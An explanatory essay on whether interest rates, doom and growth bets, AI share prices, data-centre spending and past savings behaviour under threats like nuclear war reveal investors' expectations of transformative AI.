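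If a machine will pay out 100 dollars on a known date, patient investors will pay nearly that much for it today, after allowing for interest, because they know what it will be worth. But if it pays out the day after transformative AI arrives, its last owner gains nothing. Nobody should therefore buy it from the previous owner, and by the same reasoning nobody should buy it today. Today's price then lacks the information about the future that it would normally contain.

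The world's assets are worth at least $500 trillion, and people save between a quarter and a third of global output each year. The reply estimates that tens of millions of people would have to change how much they save before interest rates moved. If so, the interest rate reflects the beliefs of ordinary savers rather than those of the best-informed investors.

The reasoning is sound for sudden extinction but weaker for abundance. In the scenario that Chow and colleagues describe, people get richer by 30 percent a year rather than overnight. With log utility, an extra dollar is still worth 27 percent as much to them after five years as at the start. An investor who made a large profit in the first few years after AI arrived would still have some use for it, so the chain of trades need not unravel. Supporters of the objection can answer that interest rates have less reason to rise if money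 keeps much of its value. That is true over one or two years, but 30 years of such growth would make the final payment on a 30-year bond almost worthless to its holder, and investors would still have plenty of time to profit from the fall in the bond's price.

### How much warning the trade needs

Chow and colleagues expected this objection. A trader who bets on rising rates does not have to wait for transformative AI, because she makes money as soon as other investors change their minds and sell their bonds. Chow and colleagues argue that anyone who refuses the bet must believe both that AI will go from apparently harmless to lethal almost overnight, which AI researchers call a *fast takeoff*, and that the forces that correct prices are weak.

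The first condition is too strict, because takeoff need not happen overnight to make the trade worthless. If bond prices fell only a month before everyone died, a trader who had made a billion dollars would have little time to use it. She needs the market to correct at least a year or two before that, and preferably longer.

People who sell bonds early are likely to make money if AI first speeds up growth for several years or causes a series of worsening disasters, because other investors would see this in the economic data and the news, and long-term rates would rise. They are unlikely to make money if AI systems go from useful assistants to uncontrollable in a few months.

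Even with a longer warning, investors might not agree about what it meant. If astronomers found an asteroid on course to hit the Earth in four years, they could calculate the date and nearly everyone would come to believe them, but people might argue about AI until the last day. In that case, a trader who privately knew the truth would gain nothing from it, because a bet on bond prices is a bet on what other investors will think in a few years.

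Low real rates are therefore better evidence against a gradual transformation than against a sudden one. Investors would have a good reason to sell long-term bonds now if they expected several years of accelerating growth before any catastrophe, but almost no reason if they expected a sudden catastrophe.

### Selling a bond fund short

The simplest version of the trade is to *short* a fund that holds long-term TIPS. The trader borrows shares in the fund, sells them, and later buys them back and returns them to the lender. If the price has fallen, she keeps the difference.

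Chow and colleagues suggested a fund with a duration of about 20 years. The duration rule implies that a three-point rise in yields would reduce its price by 60 percent. They presented this as a rough estimate, and it is too high for such a large change, because each rise in the yield takes a similar percentage off a price that has already fallen. The loss would be closer to 45 percent, so someone who had sold $100 worth of shares could buy them back for about $55.

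The trader has to pay for as long as she waits. One reader of the essay who looked into shorting this fund found that borrowing the shares cost between 4 and 6.44 percent a year. The trader must also pass on the fund's income to the lender, although she can earn interest on the cash from the sale. If the income and interest roughly cancel out, the fee alone would use up a 45 percent gain in about eleven years at the lower rate and seven at the higher one, so a trader who was right about AI but fifteen years early would lose money.

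She may also have to close the trade before yields rise. Her broker requires a deposit, called *margin*, to cover possible losses. If yields fell by one percentage point, the fund's price would rise by about 22 percent. A trader who had shorted $100 worth of the fund with a $50 deposit would lose almost half the deposit, and the broker could demand more money. If she could not pay, the broker would close the trade at a loss, and she would not benefit if yields later rose.

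Economists call such costs and risks *limits to arbitrage*, because they stop informed traders from correcting a wrong price. They help explain why the few investors who foresaw the 2008 financial crisis could get rich without moving prices much beforehand. Traders who want to bet on very distant dates also have trouble finding someone to trade with. The reader who had looked into shorting the fund later spent almost two months trying to use futures contracts to bet on short-term interest rates in December 2032, but found no buyer at an acceptable price and settled for 2029.

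Professional investors have more money but less reason to use it this way. A pension fund must be able to pay pensions in 2050, and its regulator would be unlikely to accept the risk of human extinction as a reason to stop planning for that year. Banks hold government bonds partly to meet capital rules. A trader at an investment firm earns a bonus if her forecast comes true while the firm still exists, so being right about extinction would not help her career. She may also lose her job if trading on her forecast loses money for several years. Even at Jane Street, a trading firm where some employees follow the debate about AI, nobody uses the firm's money for bets on interest rates that last several years, according to someone with inside knowledge who responded to the essay.

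For investors who expect AI to make some people very rich, buying shares in AI companies is also more attractive than betting against bonds. Still, a few have made the bond trade. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has written that he bet against 30-year government bonds.

These obstacles could easily explain why rates are half a point too low, but they are a less convincing explanation for the gap of six or thirteen points that very short timelines imply. An investor who already owns long-term bonds can sell them without borrowing or posting margin, and would avoid a large loss if rates corrected within a few years.

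### A position opened in January 2023

So far the trade has been profitable before fees. The 30-year real yield rose from about 1.6 percent when the essay appeared to 2.96 percent in early August 2026. With a duration of 20 years, the fund's price would have fallen by about 24 percent. A fee of 4 percent a year would have taken about half of the profit, and a fee of 6.4 percent most of it. People who used leveraged funds to bet against ordinary government bonds could do much better. When interest rates were at a 16-year high, one commenter noted that a triple-leveraged fund had gained more than 60 percent.

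This does not show that Chow and colleagues were right about AI. A trader who shorted the fund because she worried about government deficits would have made the same profit.

The position even seems to have lost money around the release of new AI models, when Andrews and Farboodi found that long-term yields fell. If the yield on the fund's bonds fell by ten basis points, the short seller lost about $2 for every $100 she had sold. She profited overall because yields rose by more at other times. Some of that rise may reflect slowly spreading expectations about AI, but her profit alone is not enough to determine how much.

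Nor would a loss have refuted the thesis. Rates could have fallen in a recession while investors were becoming more worried about AI.

### Loans as bets on the end of the world

A direct bet between two people seems to avoid the complications of the bond market. Nobody can collect after the world ends, so in the bet Econlib (2012) described, the optimist pays the pessimist now, and the pessimist repays the money with something extra if the world is still there on an agreed date.

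The economist Bryan Caplan (2017) made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned that AI could kill everyone. Caplan paid Yudkowsky 100 dollars in January 2017, and Yudkowsky owes him 200 dollars, adjusted for inflation, unless uncontrolled AI has ended the world before January 1, 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface on that date.

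Doubling money in 13 years takes a return of about 5.5 percent a year, since 1.055¹³ is about 2. Caplan described the deal as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below that level. The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments, "How is this different from any other loan?" A mortgage borrower also wouldn't have to repay if the world ended.

We can infer little from Caplan's side of the bet about how safe he thinks AI is. If he could have put his 100 dollars in a government bond earning 1 percent a year above inflation, he would have had about 114 dollars by 2030. The bet is better for him on average if he thinks the chance of getting his 200 dollars is more than 57 percent. He says he considers AI doom fanciful, but someone who saw a 30 percent chance of it could have made the same bet. He also had to consider whether Yudkowsky would be able and willing to pay thirteen years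 later.

Yudkowsky's side of the bet seems more informative. If he valued money equally at both dates, he would take 100 dollars now and owe 200 later only if he thought he had at most a 50 percent chance of having to repay. But people who don't fear AI also borrow at 5.5 percent above inflation, and many pay far more on credit cards. Yudkowsky said in the comments that the bet did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance". Caplan had won all his public bets and Yudkowsky had recently lost two, so Yudkowsky was jokingly trying to use Caplan's luck to save the world.

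In *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan 2026), Greg Colbourn borrows 250 dollars and owes 500, again adjusted for inflation and due in January 2030. He has less than four years to repay, so the real interest rate is at least 19 percent. Caplan thinks AI doomers should find this deal even more attractive than the first, because AI has advanced faster than most people expected.

Colbourn had made a larger bet in 2024. He took 10,000 euros as a donation to PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development, and promised to pay back 20,000 plus inflation at the end of 2027, which works out at about 21 percent a year. He thought there was roughly a 50 percent chance that he would never have to repay, so he expected to roughly break even. Critics said he should have looked for a cheaper loan. He replied that banks would not lend to him because his income was irregular, but he could borrow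 against his cryptocurrency at about 10 percent.

Colbourn paid the higher rate mainly to show publicly that he was serious, and because he thought PauseAI could use the money better in 2024 than later. Even someone certain that the world will end has no financial reason to take the more expensive of two otherwise identical loans, so the gap between 10 and 21 percent measures what publicity was worth to him, not how likely he thought extinction was.

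*Loans are bets on doom* argues that anyone can bet on the end of the world by asking a bank for a loan on which all the interest and principal fall due at the end of the term. Lenders worry about being repaid, especially by a borrower who plans to spend everything first, so they usually require land as security for such loans. This limits how much a pessimist can bet. A person who owns nothing may be unable to borrow much, even if they are completely convinced that everyone will die by 2030.

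### Bets on growth and prediction markets

A bet on abundance can pay out after abundance arrives, because the winner will be alive to collect. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet $60,000 on explosive economic growth in the United States, against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. Ho put up $200,000 of the $240,000.

According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if real output per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15 percent above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. Measuring from the previous peak means that a rebound after a recession doesn't count.

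Nobody pays until the bet is settled, so it contains no loan and no interest rate. The agreement gives the implied probability of explosive growth as 20 percent, because a person who stakes 1 dollar to win 4 breaks even at that probability. But this assumes that a dollar matters as much after explosive growth as without it. If it does not, the probability at which the bet breaks even changes:

| Value of a dollar after explosive growth, compared with no such growth | Break-even probability |
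|---|---|
| Twice as much | 11% |
| The same | 20% |
| Half as much | 33% |
| A quarter as much | 50% |

If both sides expect a dollar to matter half as much, MacAskill's side should accept the bet only if they put the chance of explosive growth above 33 percent, and Moll's side should accept if they put it below that. MacAskill's own winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks, so their value to him depends on how useful such donations would be by then. The bet also covers only one kind of transformative AI, because MacAskill's side collects nothing if AI kills everyone before output has grown enough.

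Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a bet that covers both extremes. Karnofsky, who expects AI to change the world economy dramatically but does not know whether for better or worse, wins $5,000 if either happens by the end of 2044. Including both outcomes matches the definition of transformative AI more closely, but Karnofsky would have trouble collecting after a sufficiently bad disaster.

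Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, have the same weakness. A contract that pays 1 dollar if humanity is extinct by 2030 is worthless even to a buyer who is sure that extinction will happen by then. If it nevertheless trades at 3 cents, someone who thinks extinction is impossible can sell it, but she must set aside 97 cents for about three years to earn those 3 cents, a return of roughly 1 percent a year. A government bond would pay her more, so the price may stay at 3 cents even if no trader believes in the danger.

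Chow and colleagues would like to see real-money markets in long-run economic growth, which could at least pay out in the abundance scenario. They have less trust in Metaculus and in Manifold, a play-money betting site, because forecasters there can't make large profits by correcting a mistake. But forecasters who want a good score have no reason to adjust their answers just because money may lose its value. These sites also can't reward a correct forecast of extinction, because nobody would be left to score it.

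## What share prices and AI companies' spending show

Most people who want to bet on AI buy shares. In November 2026, Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares to the public at $83 each, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Ortutay (2026). Anthropic (2026) reported third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion, so the share price valued the company at about 22 times a year's revenue at that rate.

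Investors must expect a lot of growth, but not necessarily transformative AI. If revenue grew fivefold within a few years and the company kept a quarter of it as profit, today's share price would be about 18 times yearly profit per share, which is ordinary for a large company. In an appendix to their essay on interest rates, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish call it "simply futile" to work out AI timelines from share prices.

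### When faster growth makes a share cheaper

A share is worth the dividends its owner expects, discounted because they come later. If dividends grow at a steady rate forever, the price is next year's dividend divided by the gap between the discount rate and that growth rate. Transformative AI could raise both rates.

Suppose a company will pay $1 next year and its dividends then grow as fast as the economy. Ignoring risk, the discount rate comes from the Ramsey rule, r = ρ + σg, with ρ at 3 percent. The effect of faster growth then depends entirely on σ, the dislike of uneven consumption:

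| σ | Price if the economy grows 2% a year | Price if it grows 5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $50.00 | $200.00 |
| 1 | $33.33 | $33.33 |
| 2 | $20.00 | $12.50 |

With σ at 2, the discount rate rises from 7 to 13 percent, and the share loses more than a third of its value even though its dividends grow faster. To keep the price at $20, the company would have to pay $1.60 next year instead of $1. (Chow and colleagues make the same point but seem to have reversed the condition. Under their own rule, faster growth lowers share prices when σ is above 1, not below.)

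Comparing AI shares with other shares removes much of this problem, because a higher real interest rate reduces the value of both. One reader of the appendix defended chipmakers' shares as evidence for this reason, and pointed out that Nvidia's had risen about 161 percent in less than a year. But the comparison mostly shows which companies investors expect to get the profits, and a company can take a larger share of an economy that grows at its usual pace. In a second discussion of the piece by Chow and colleagues, another reader noted that nobody knows what Nvidia would be worth if investors gave no thought to general AI.

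The gains may also go to people who own no AI shares. Competition could pass them on to customers, and a government might nationalise a company that had built something so powerful. In 2023, Chow and colleagues also pointed out that the leading developers were not listed on any stock exchange. This objection is weaker now that Anthropic is listed. OpenAI, however, was still private in December 2026, with a target valuation of $1.25 trillion according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026).

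The possibility of extinction makes share prices even harder to interpret. Suppose a share is worth $100 without transformative AI, $300 if AI brings abundance and nothing if everyone dies. An investor who values money equally in every case will pay $100 if she thinks transformative AI will never come, and the same $100 if she is certain it is imminent but gives extinction a two-thirds chance.

### Buying AI shares out of fear

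AI share prices can also be high because people who expect AI to hurt them buy the shares as insurance. The worried workers in Maresca's 2026 model can buy only safe bonds, but *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) lets them buy listed AI shares, which pay more if AI takes their income.

Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, assumes a small yearly chance of a "singularity" that raises the economy's total consumption by half but cuts the typical household's consumption by a quarter. The rest goes to people who hold private stakes in AI companies. With the strong dislike of risk that Chen assumes, a dollar then matters about 3.2 times as much to the household as before. Dividends on AI shares also rise to 3.2 times their old level, while dividends on other shares rise by only a fifth. The model gives these prices, as multiples of the yearly dividend:

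| Yearly chance of a singularity | Share of singularities that end in extinction | AI shares | Other shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 |

A 1 percent yearly chance makes AI shares twice as expensive as others, even though that is only about a 10 percent chance within ten years. By this account, investors with long timelines could pay very high prices. The risk of extinction lowers the premium, because investors can't benefit from the insurance if they don't survive.

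Nearly all of the premium in this model comes from the household's fear of losing out in a singularity. With no chance of a singularity, Chen's formulas give a price of about 9.5 times dividends for every share. If we add a 1 percent yearly chance of one but let the household share equally in the gains, AI shares fall slightly, to about 9.1 times dividends, because a household that expects to be richer values the payout less.

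The size of the effect depends on numbers that Chen chose rather than estimated. If the household lost half its consumption in a singularity that made the economy ten times larger, the model would give no finite price. The premium also exists only because households cannot buy the private stakes. Anthropic's public offering sold roughly 6 percent of the company, which should make such insurance a little easier to get. If Chen is right, the offering should also reduce what people will pay for other AI shares.

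The evidence for the model is thin. Chen shows that the technology-heavy Nasdaq index has risen about 50 percent more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but many Nasdaq companies have little to do with AI, many companies in the S&P 500 are involved in it, and higher profits explain part of the difference. If investors badly wanted this insurance, AI shares should also jump when a new release makes AI look closer, but share prices barely reacted to the releases that Andrews and Farboodi studied. AI agents wrote most of the paper from Chen's outline, and Chen's preface says that one proposition is wrong as written. That proposition is about whether households would block AI development, so the prices above do not depend on it.

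### Growth expectations behind the data centres

Companies that build data centres bet on AI more directly than people who buy shares. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together invested $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025, and forecasts for 2026 came to about $755 billion. Wachter and Wachter estimate $1.09 trillion for 2027, and ask how much more productive these companies must think AI has become for such spending to be profitable.

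In their model, a company adds equipment until the last piece just earns back its cost, and the amount it wants rises in proportion to productivity. A quarter of the equipment wears out each year, so the $155 billion spent in 2022 would have maintained a stock worth $620 billion. Spending of about $2.45 trillion from 2024 to 2027 is enough to expand the stock to $1.67 trillion and keep it there, so the companies seem to believe that productivity in the AI sector has risen to about 2.7 times its earlier level.

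Because the sector is small, this adds only about 5 percentage points to American output by 2030. On a call hosted by The Capitol Forum, Jessica Wachter described this gain as "already baked in" and compared its yearly effect to that of the information technology boom of the 1990s.

The larger figures in the paper come from an assumption about what happens next. Wachter and Wachter suppose that AI productivity has a 50 percent chance of jumping by the same factor again in 2029, and another 50 percent chance in 2030:

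| Further jumps | Probability | Addition to output by 2030 | AI sector's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5 points | 8% |
| One | 50% | 20 points | 19% |
| Two | 25% | 58 points | 39% |

The average of these outcomes is about 26 points. Wachter and Wachter gave each jump a 50 percent chance because that represents the greatest possible uncertainty, and they cite the wide spread of published AI forecasts in support. If the chance were 10 percent, the average would be between 8 and 9 points, and the model would fit the spending up to 2027 just as well. So most of the predicted growth depends on stated beliefs, not on what companies have spent. Even the highest figure, which they call the singularity scenario, equals growth of about 7 percent a year over seven years, far below the 30 percent that Chow and colleagues had in mind.

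For the years after 2030, they use share prices. In May 2026, the S&P 500 cost about 94 times its yearly dividends, which is a dividend yield of 1.06 percent. They add a 5 percent premium for risk to the 30-year real interest rate, round the total to 8 percent, and conclude that investors expect dividends to grow by about 7 percent a year. With a 3 percent premium, their estimate of growth would have been below 5 percent.

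It is also uncertain how far the spending reflects a belief in higher productivity. Three-quarters of the $2.45 trillion consists of forecasts for 2026 and estimates for 2027. Companies may be caught up in a bubble, as telecommunications firms were when they laid too much fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s. They may also be competing for a market that only a few can win, in which case each could invest sensibly and they could still build too much overall. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout* (2026) describes cloud companies' spending as partly defensive, because a company that does not invest may lose customers and partnerships with AI developers. A manager could invest to avoid those losses without having a strong view about AI.

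Wachter and Wachter tried to allow for the race by treating each company as if it expected to be the only survivor. The implied jump in productivity still ranged from 2.0 times for Amazon to 6.1 times for Oracle. In slides on the paper, they calculate that allowing for how late most of the spending comes would raise the overall estimate from 2.7 times to between 3.4 and 5.0 times.

Either way, the spending implies less than some AI leaders predict. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects AI to amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center" within a few years. Wachter and Wachter interpret this as 300 million additional workers producing $52 trillion a year, or 22 times the AI sector's 2027 output in their model. Reaching that output would take about three further jumps in productivity, one more than in their singularity scenario.

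### Why AI companies don't buy more computers

Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei about this gap in a February 2026 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast. Amodei had given even odds that the country of geniuses would arrive within one to three years, and at least a 95 percent chance that it would arrive within ten. Patel said he would happily buy $5 trillion worth of computing power to run one, and asked why Anthropic was being careful.

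Amodei answered that a company has to order data centres a year or two before it knows what it will earn from them. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold each year and was running at about $10 billion a year at the start of 2026. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. But if Anthropic bought computing power on that scale and revenue came to only $800 billion, "there's no hedge on earth" that could save it from bankruptcy. He was fairly sure about the technology but much less sure how soon customers would pay for it, a delay that might be one or two years, or conceivably five.

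The reply is sound as far as it goes. Suppose a cautious order would leave a company worth $1 trillion, while a huge one would make it worth $3 trillion if the revenue came on time and nothing if it came a year late. The huge order is better on average only if the chance of revenue arriving on time is above one-third. Someone who gives the technology even odds of arriving within one to three years, and expects a further delay before the revenue, could easily put the chance for any particular year below one-third. His refusal to order more is therefore some evidence of when he expects revenue, but very little evidence of when he expects the technology.

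Patel had two good answers. A country of geniuses would not have to wait for slow customers, since it could start its own companies or work on better AI. And even if it took three years, Anthropic should want about $10 trillion of computing power by 2029. Amodei replied that the whole industry was heading that way, adding 10 to 15 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2026 and perhaps 300 in 2029. At $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt, 300 gigawatts would cost $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year. But most of that is his forecast rather than signed orders, so it is another stated belief. Patel thought Amodei's caution would suit someone who expected AI to produce trillions of dollars of value in ten years. Amodei disagreed, saying he found it hard to imagine that revenue would not reach trillions before 2030.

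A larger order now looks like the better choice, because Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was more than 12 times what it had been a year earlier, above the tenfold growth that Amodei had been unwilling to bet the company on. His caution may still have been sincere, since a bet that would have paid off can still be too risky to make. Amodei also suspected that some competitors were spending huge sums "because it sounds cool", without working out the risks. If he is right, a company's heavy spending is no better a guide to its beliefs than cautious spending is.

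### Advertising, share sales and a 100-year bond

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI tests ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Advertising seems an odd business to build for a company that expects to transform the world economy within a few years. Axios' *DeepMind CEO "surprised" OpenAI moved so fast on ads* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expressed surprise that OpenAI had moved so soon. He is a competitor, and he expects general AI in five to ten years, later than some of his rivals do.

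OpenAI says in Fortune (2026) that advertising diversifies its revenue and helps more people use its products. A company that expects a short timeline also needs money now, and as Amodei told Patel, a developer without revenue could not raise the funds for next year's computers. Advertising would be better evidence that OpenAI expects a long timeline if the company slowed its AI progress to pursue it, for example by moving its best researchers to advertising.

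Selling shares is similarly ambiguous. An owner who was sure that AI would soon make her company far more valuable might keep her whole stake. But a company that believes the next few years are decisive has good reason to want money immediately, and Anthropic's offering and a private sale alongside it raised about $119.5 billion.

In February 2026, Alphabet sold a 100-year bond, the first from a technology company since Motorola's in 1997, according to Reuters' *Alphabet sells rare 100-year bond to fund AI expansion as spending surges* (2026). *The 100-Year AI Bet* (2026) reports that the bond was for £1 billion at 6.125 percent yearly interest, and that investors asked for nearly ten times as much as was for sale. This demand does not by itself show that the investors expect a fairly normal world in 2126.

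Buyers of Alphabet's bond hardly need to think about 2126. Discounted at 6.125 percent, the final repayment of £100 is worth only 26 pence today. Interest from the first ten years makes up about 45 percent of the bond's value, and interest from the first thirty makes up 83 percent. A buyer is therefore exposed to roughly the same decades as someone who buys a 30-year government bond, but also faces British inflation and the risk that Alphabet fails.

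Alphabet's side of the deal is no more informative. A borrower that expected abundance or extinction would gladly promise to repay in a century, but so would one that wanted to fix its interest costs for a long time. The £1 billion was also less than 1 percent of what Alphabet planned to invest that year.

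## How people saved and invested under earlier threats to their future

Neither share prices nor a 100-year bond reveals much about when investors expect transformative AI. The savings of individuals might reveal more, but only if people who expect a shorter future save less. Economists have tested this by studying Americans who feared nuclear war, families with a fatal hereditary disease, people in Malawi whose life expectancy rose, and a religious group that expected the world to end on a specific date.

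### Fear of nuclear war

At the end of 1983, 52 percent of Americans told Gallup that the chance of a world war within ten years was at least 50 percent. By 1989 only 29 percent thought so. If people save less when they fear an early death, American saving should have been lower when more people feared a world war.

Slemrod (1986), in *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War*, tested whether Americans saved less after the Second World War when they felt more threatened by nuclear war. Slemrod added a measure of perceived threat to a standard equation for predicting how much a country saves, such as the Doomsday Clock, on which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* shows how close its experts think the world is to catastrophe. The data suggested that Americans did save less when the threat was greater. Russett et al. (1994), in *Did Americans Expectations of Nuclear-War Reduce Their Savings*,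 combined the *Bulletin*'s measure with a long series of opinion polls and found that expectations of war significantly reduced saving in much of the period from 1948 to 1993.

Fear of war rose and fell only a few times in those 45 years, while taxes, pensions and inflation also changed, so it is hard to say which of them affected saving. Comparisons between countries have the same weakness. Americans expected nuclear war more than people almost anywhere else and saved less than people in most industrial countries, but that may have been because credit was easy to get. Researchers planning a new survey wrote in a grant summary, listed on Grantome, that earlier work supported the link between fear of war and saving "but not conclusively".

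Surveys of individuals avoid some of these problems because respondents live under the same tax and pension laws. Russett and Slemrod (1992), in *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, used telephone interviews from April and October 1990. People who said they were more afraid of nuclear war were less likely to be saving, as opposed to drawing down their savings. Recent changes in saving and plans for future saving showed the same pattern. These results held after Russett and Slemrod controlled for many demographic, economic and psychological differences.

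People who fear nuclear war may differ from others in ways that a telephone interview does not pick up. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986), a review of more than 50 studies, reports that people who were anxious about nuclear war also tended to have low self-esteem, use drugs and feel unsupported by others. Any of these could reduce saving independently of the fear of war.

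Fiske also found a wide gap between what most people believed and how they lived. Their answers implied about a one-in-three chance of dying in a nuclear attack, yet they seldom worried about it, and "most people do nothing", by which Fiske meant that they did not sign petitions, write to politicians or join campaigns. This inaction is poor evidence of disbelief, since someone can be terrified of a war and still know that her letter won't prevent it. Saving is a better test because someone who fears a war can benefit from spending her money now, whatever everyone else does.

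For someone who saw a one-in-three chance of dying over forty years, the risk was about 1 percent a year. By the Euler equation, she would want roughly one extra percentage point of interest to save as much as she would have without that risk. An effect of that size is hard to distinguish from all the other reasons people save. The Gallup answers about world war imply a much larger effect, because a 50 percent chance within ten years is almost 7 percent a year. But Fiske reports that the average person thought nuclear war fairly unlikely within ten years. Asking about a world war rather than a nuclear war was enough on its own to change the apparent level of fear a great deal.

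A nuclear war could also leave survivors who badly needed their savings, so fear of one may lead people to save as a precaution. Chow and colleagues consider the nuclear studies severely limited as evidence about extinction. One study they mention compares companies rather than whole countries or decades. It found that during the Cuban missile crisis, shares did worse for companies headquartered in cities that Soviet missiles were more likely to hit. Investors evidently took the danger seriously within days. But they were still choosing between companies, which makes sense only for people who expect to survive.

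### Huntington's disease

Huntington's disease is a hereditary brain disorder. Symptoms usually begin between ages 30 and 50, and death follows about twenty years later. A child of someone with the disease has a 50 percent chance of inheriting it, and since 1993 a blood test has been able to show for certain whether the child did.

*Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments* (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2013) compares people with and without the mutation that causes Huntington's disease, all of whom had the same risk of inheriting it. Inheritance is random, so the comparison comes close to an experiment. Carriers completed less education and less job training. Those who learned early that they carried the mutation were about 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

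Oster and colleagues estimate the elasticity of college attendance with respect to life expectancy at around 1.0, so a 10 percent shorter life expectancy goes with about 10 percent less college attendance. This is roughly what we would expect if people treat education as an investment. Someone who graduates at 22 and works until 65 has 43 years to earn back the cost. A carrier of the Huntington's mutation who can expect good health only until about 50 has 28 years, or 35 percent fewer. The disease impairs thinking, so a few carriers may have left college because they were already ill, but symptoms are rare at that age.

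*Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, an earlier paper by the same researchers (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2011), studied 1,001 people at risk of Huntington disease who had not been tested for the mutation when they joined. Researchers interviewed and examined them roughly every nine months from 1999 to 2010, at about 40 sites in the United States and Canada. The test would have cost them a few hundred dollars at most, but fewer than 10 percent took it during the study.

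At each visit, an examiner judged from the person's movements how likely it was that the disease had begun, and participants estimated their own chance of carrying the gene. Among untested people whose examiner was at least 99 percent sure the disease had begun, the average estimate was 52 percent, and 11 percent said they had no chance of carrying the gene.

Their behaviour was even more optimistic. After adjusting for age and sex, Oster and colleagues found that people who were sure they carried the gene were more than twice as likely to have retired as people who were sure they did not. People who were unsure retired at the same rate as those who were sure they did not carry it, even when their symptoms indicated at least a 90 percent chance that they did. Decisions about marriage and children nearly always followed the same pattern. An observer inferring the unsure group's beliefs from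 their choices would have concluded that they saw no danger, though many would have put their odds of carrying the gene at about even.

One innocent explanation for part of this is that retirement is close to an all-or-nothing decision. Suppose retiring early would cost a woman $300,000 in lost earnings if she is not a carrier, but having her remaining good years free would be worth $100,000 to her if she is. It would then make sense for her to retire early only if she put her chance of being a carrier above 75 percent. At 50 percent, she would sensibly make the same choice as someone who put her chance at zero.

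Oster and colleagues accept that a standard model can produce such choices if the costs happen to be right, but they don't think it can explain why people's estimates were so far below the examiners', or why half or more of those at risk eventually take the test merely to confirm what they already know from their symptoms. They prefer a model in which people get pleasure from looking forward to a healthy life. Someone who has not taken the test can choose to believe she is probably fine, but she must then act on that belief. She enjoys years of hope, but some of her decisions later turn out to be bad. As the real risk grows, the decisions get worse, so she becomes more likely to take the test. In this model, making the test entirely free would raise the share who take it only from 5 to 10 percent, because people avoid the test to keep their hope.

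All the participants had chosen not to be tested before they joined, so the study may overestimate how common this attitude is. Oster and colleagues think the overestimate is small because so few people at risk take the test. They also report similar but weaker signs of this attitude in cancer screening and HIV testing.

### Longer lives in Malawi

Chow and colleagues cite two studies from Malawi of people whose prospects improved. One compared places that received a new AIDS treatment at different times. Where the treatment arrived, life expectancy rose considerably, and people saved more and spent more on education.

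The treatment could have raised savings and schooling without anybody thinking about the future, because healthier people can work more and a family that earns more can afford both. The second study avoids this problem because it changed people's beliefs without changing their health or income. Many Malawians underestimated how long they would live. After researchers gave some of them accurate information, that group invested more in farming and livestock, so the new belief must have caused the increase.

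These people learned only that their chances of survival were better than they had thought, not when they would die. They still changed their plans, unlike the uncertain participants in the Huntington's study. This may be because the Malawians received good news. In Oster and colleagues' preferred model, people resist evidence that would spoil their hopes, but they have no reason to resist hearing that they will probably live longer.

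Chow and colleagues consider these studies and the work on college attendance the best evidence for the extinction half of the interest-rate argument. They support the claim that expected lifespan affects how much a person puts aside for later, though buying cattle and going to college are not the same as holding bonds. The findings may even understate the effect of extinction, because a woman who expects to die young can still save for her children, and extinction would remove that reason too.

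### Five dollars before the end of the world

Harold Camping, a Christian broadcaster in California, taught that God would take true believers up to heaven on May 21, 2011, and that everyone left behind would die within months. His followers therefore named a date only weeks ahead, which is very rare in the study of beliefs about catastrophe.

Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2016), in *The economics of faith*, offered some of these followers a choice between 5 dollars immediately and various larger sums, up to 500 dollars, payable after May 21. They made the same offers to Seventh-day Adventists, who also expect Christ to return but do not set a date. As far as the researchers knew, nobody had used real money to measure religious beliefs before.

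Nearly all of Camping's followers took $5 rather than wait for $500. The Adventists were generally willing to wait for far smaller amounts.

If a dollar is worth the same to someone before and after the date, and she trusts the researchers to pay, her refusal puts a ceiling on the chance she gives to still being here:

| Sum she refuses in favour of 5 dollars now | Highest chance she can give to being here to spend it |
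|---|---|
| $10 | 50% |
| $50 | 10% |
| $100 | 5% |
| $500 | 1% |

The upper limit stays low even if both assumptions are badly wrong. If she thinks the researchers are only 50 percent likely to pay, refusing 500 dollars still means she gives herself at most a 2 percent chance of being here. If she also expects a dollar to matter half as much to her in June as in May, the limit rises to 4 percent.

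Savings could not have produced such a narrow range, because they also depend on things other than belief. One follower might have emptied her bank account to pay for billboards warning other people. Another might have left hers alone because her husband thought Camping was a fraud, or because there was nothing she wanted to buy. The offer of 5 dollars removed almost all of these other influences. It required no planning or consent from anyone else, was too small to affect anyone's standard of living, and paid the believer while she could still spend the money.

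The short delay matters just as much, because a dollar's value to her is unlikely to change for ordinary reasons within a few weeks. Comparing her with the Adventists helps test other explanations, such as impatience and reluctance to rely on a stranger's promise. If these had been the main reasons for taking the 5 dollars, the Adventists should have taken it too.

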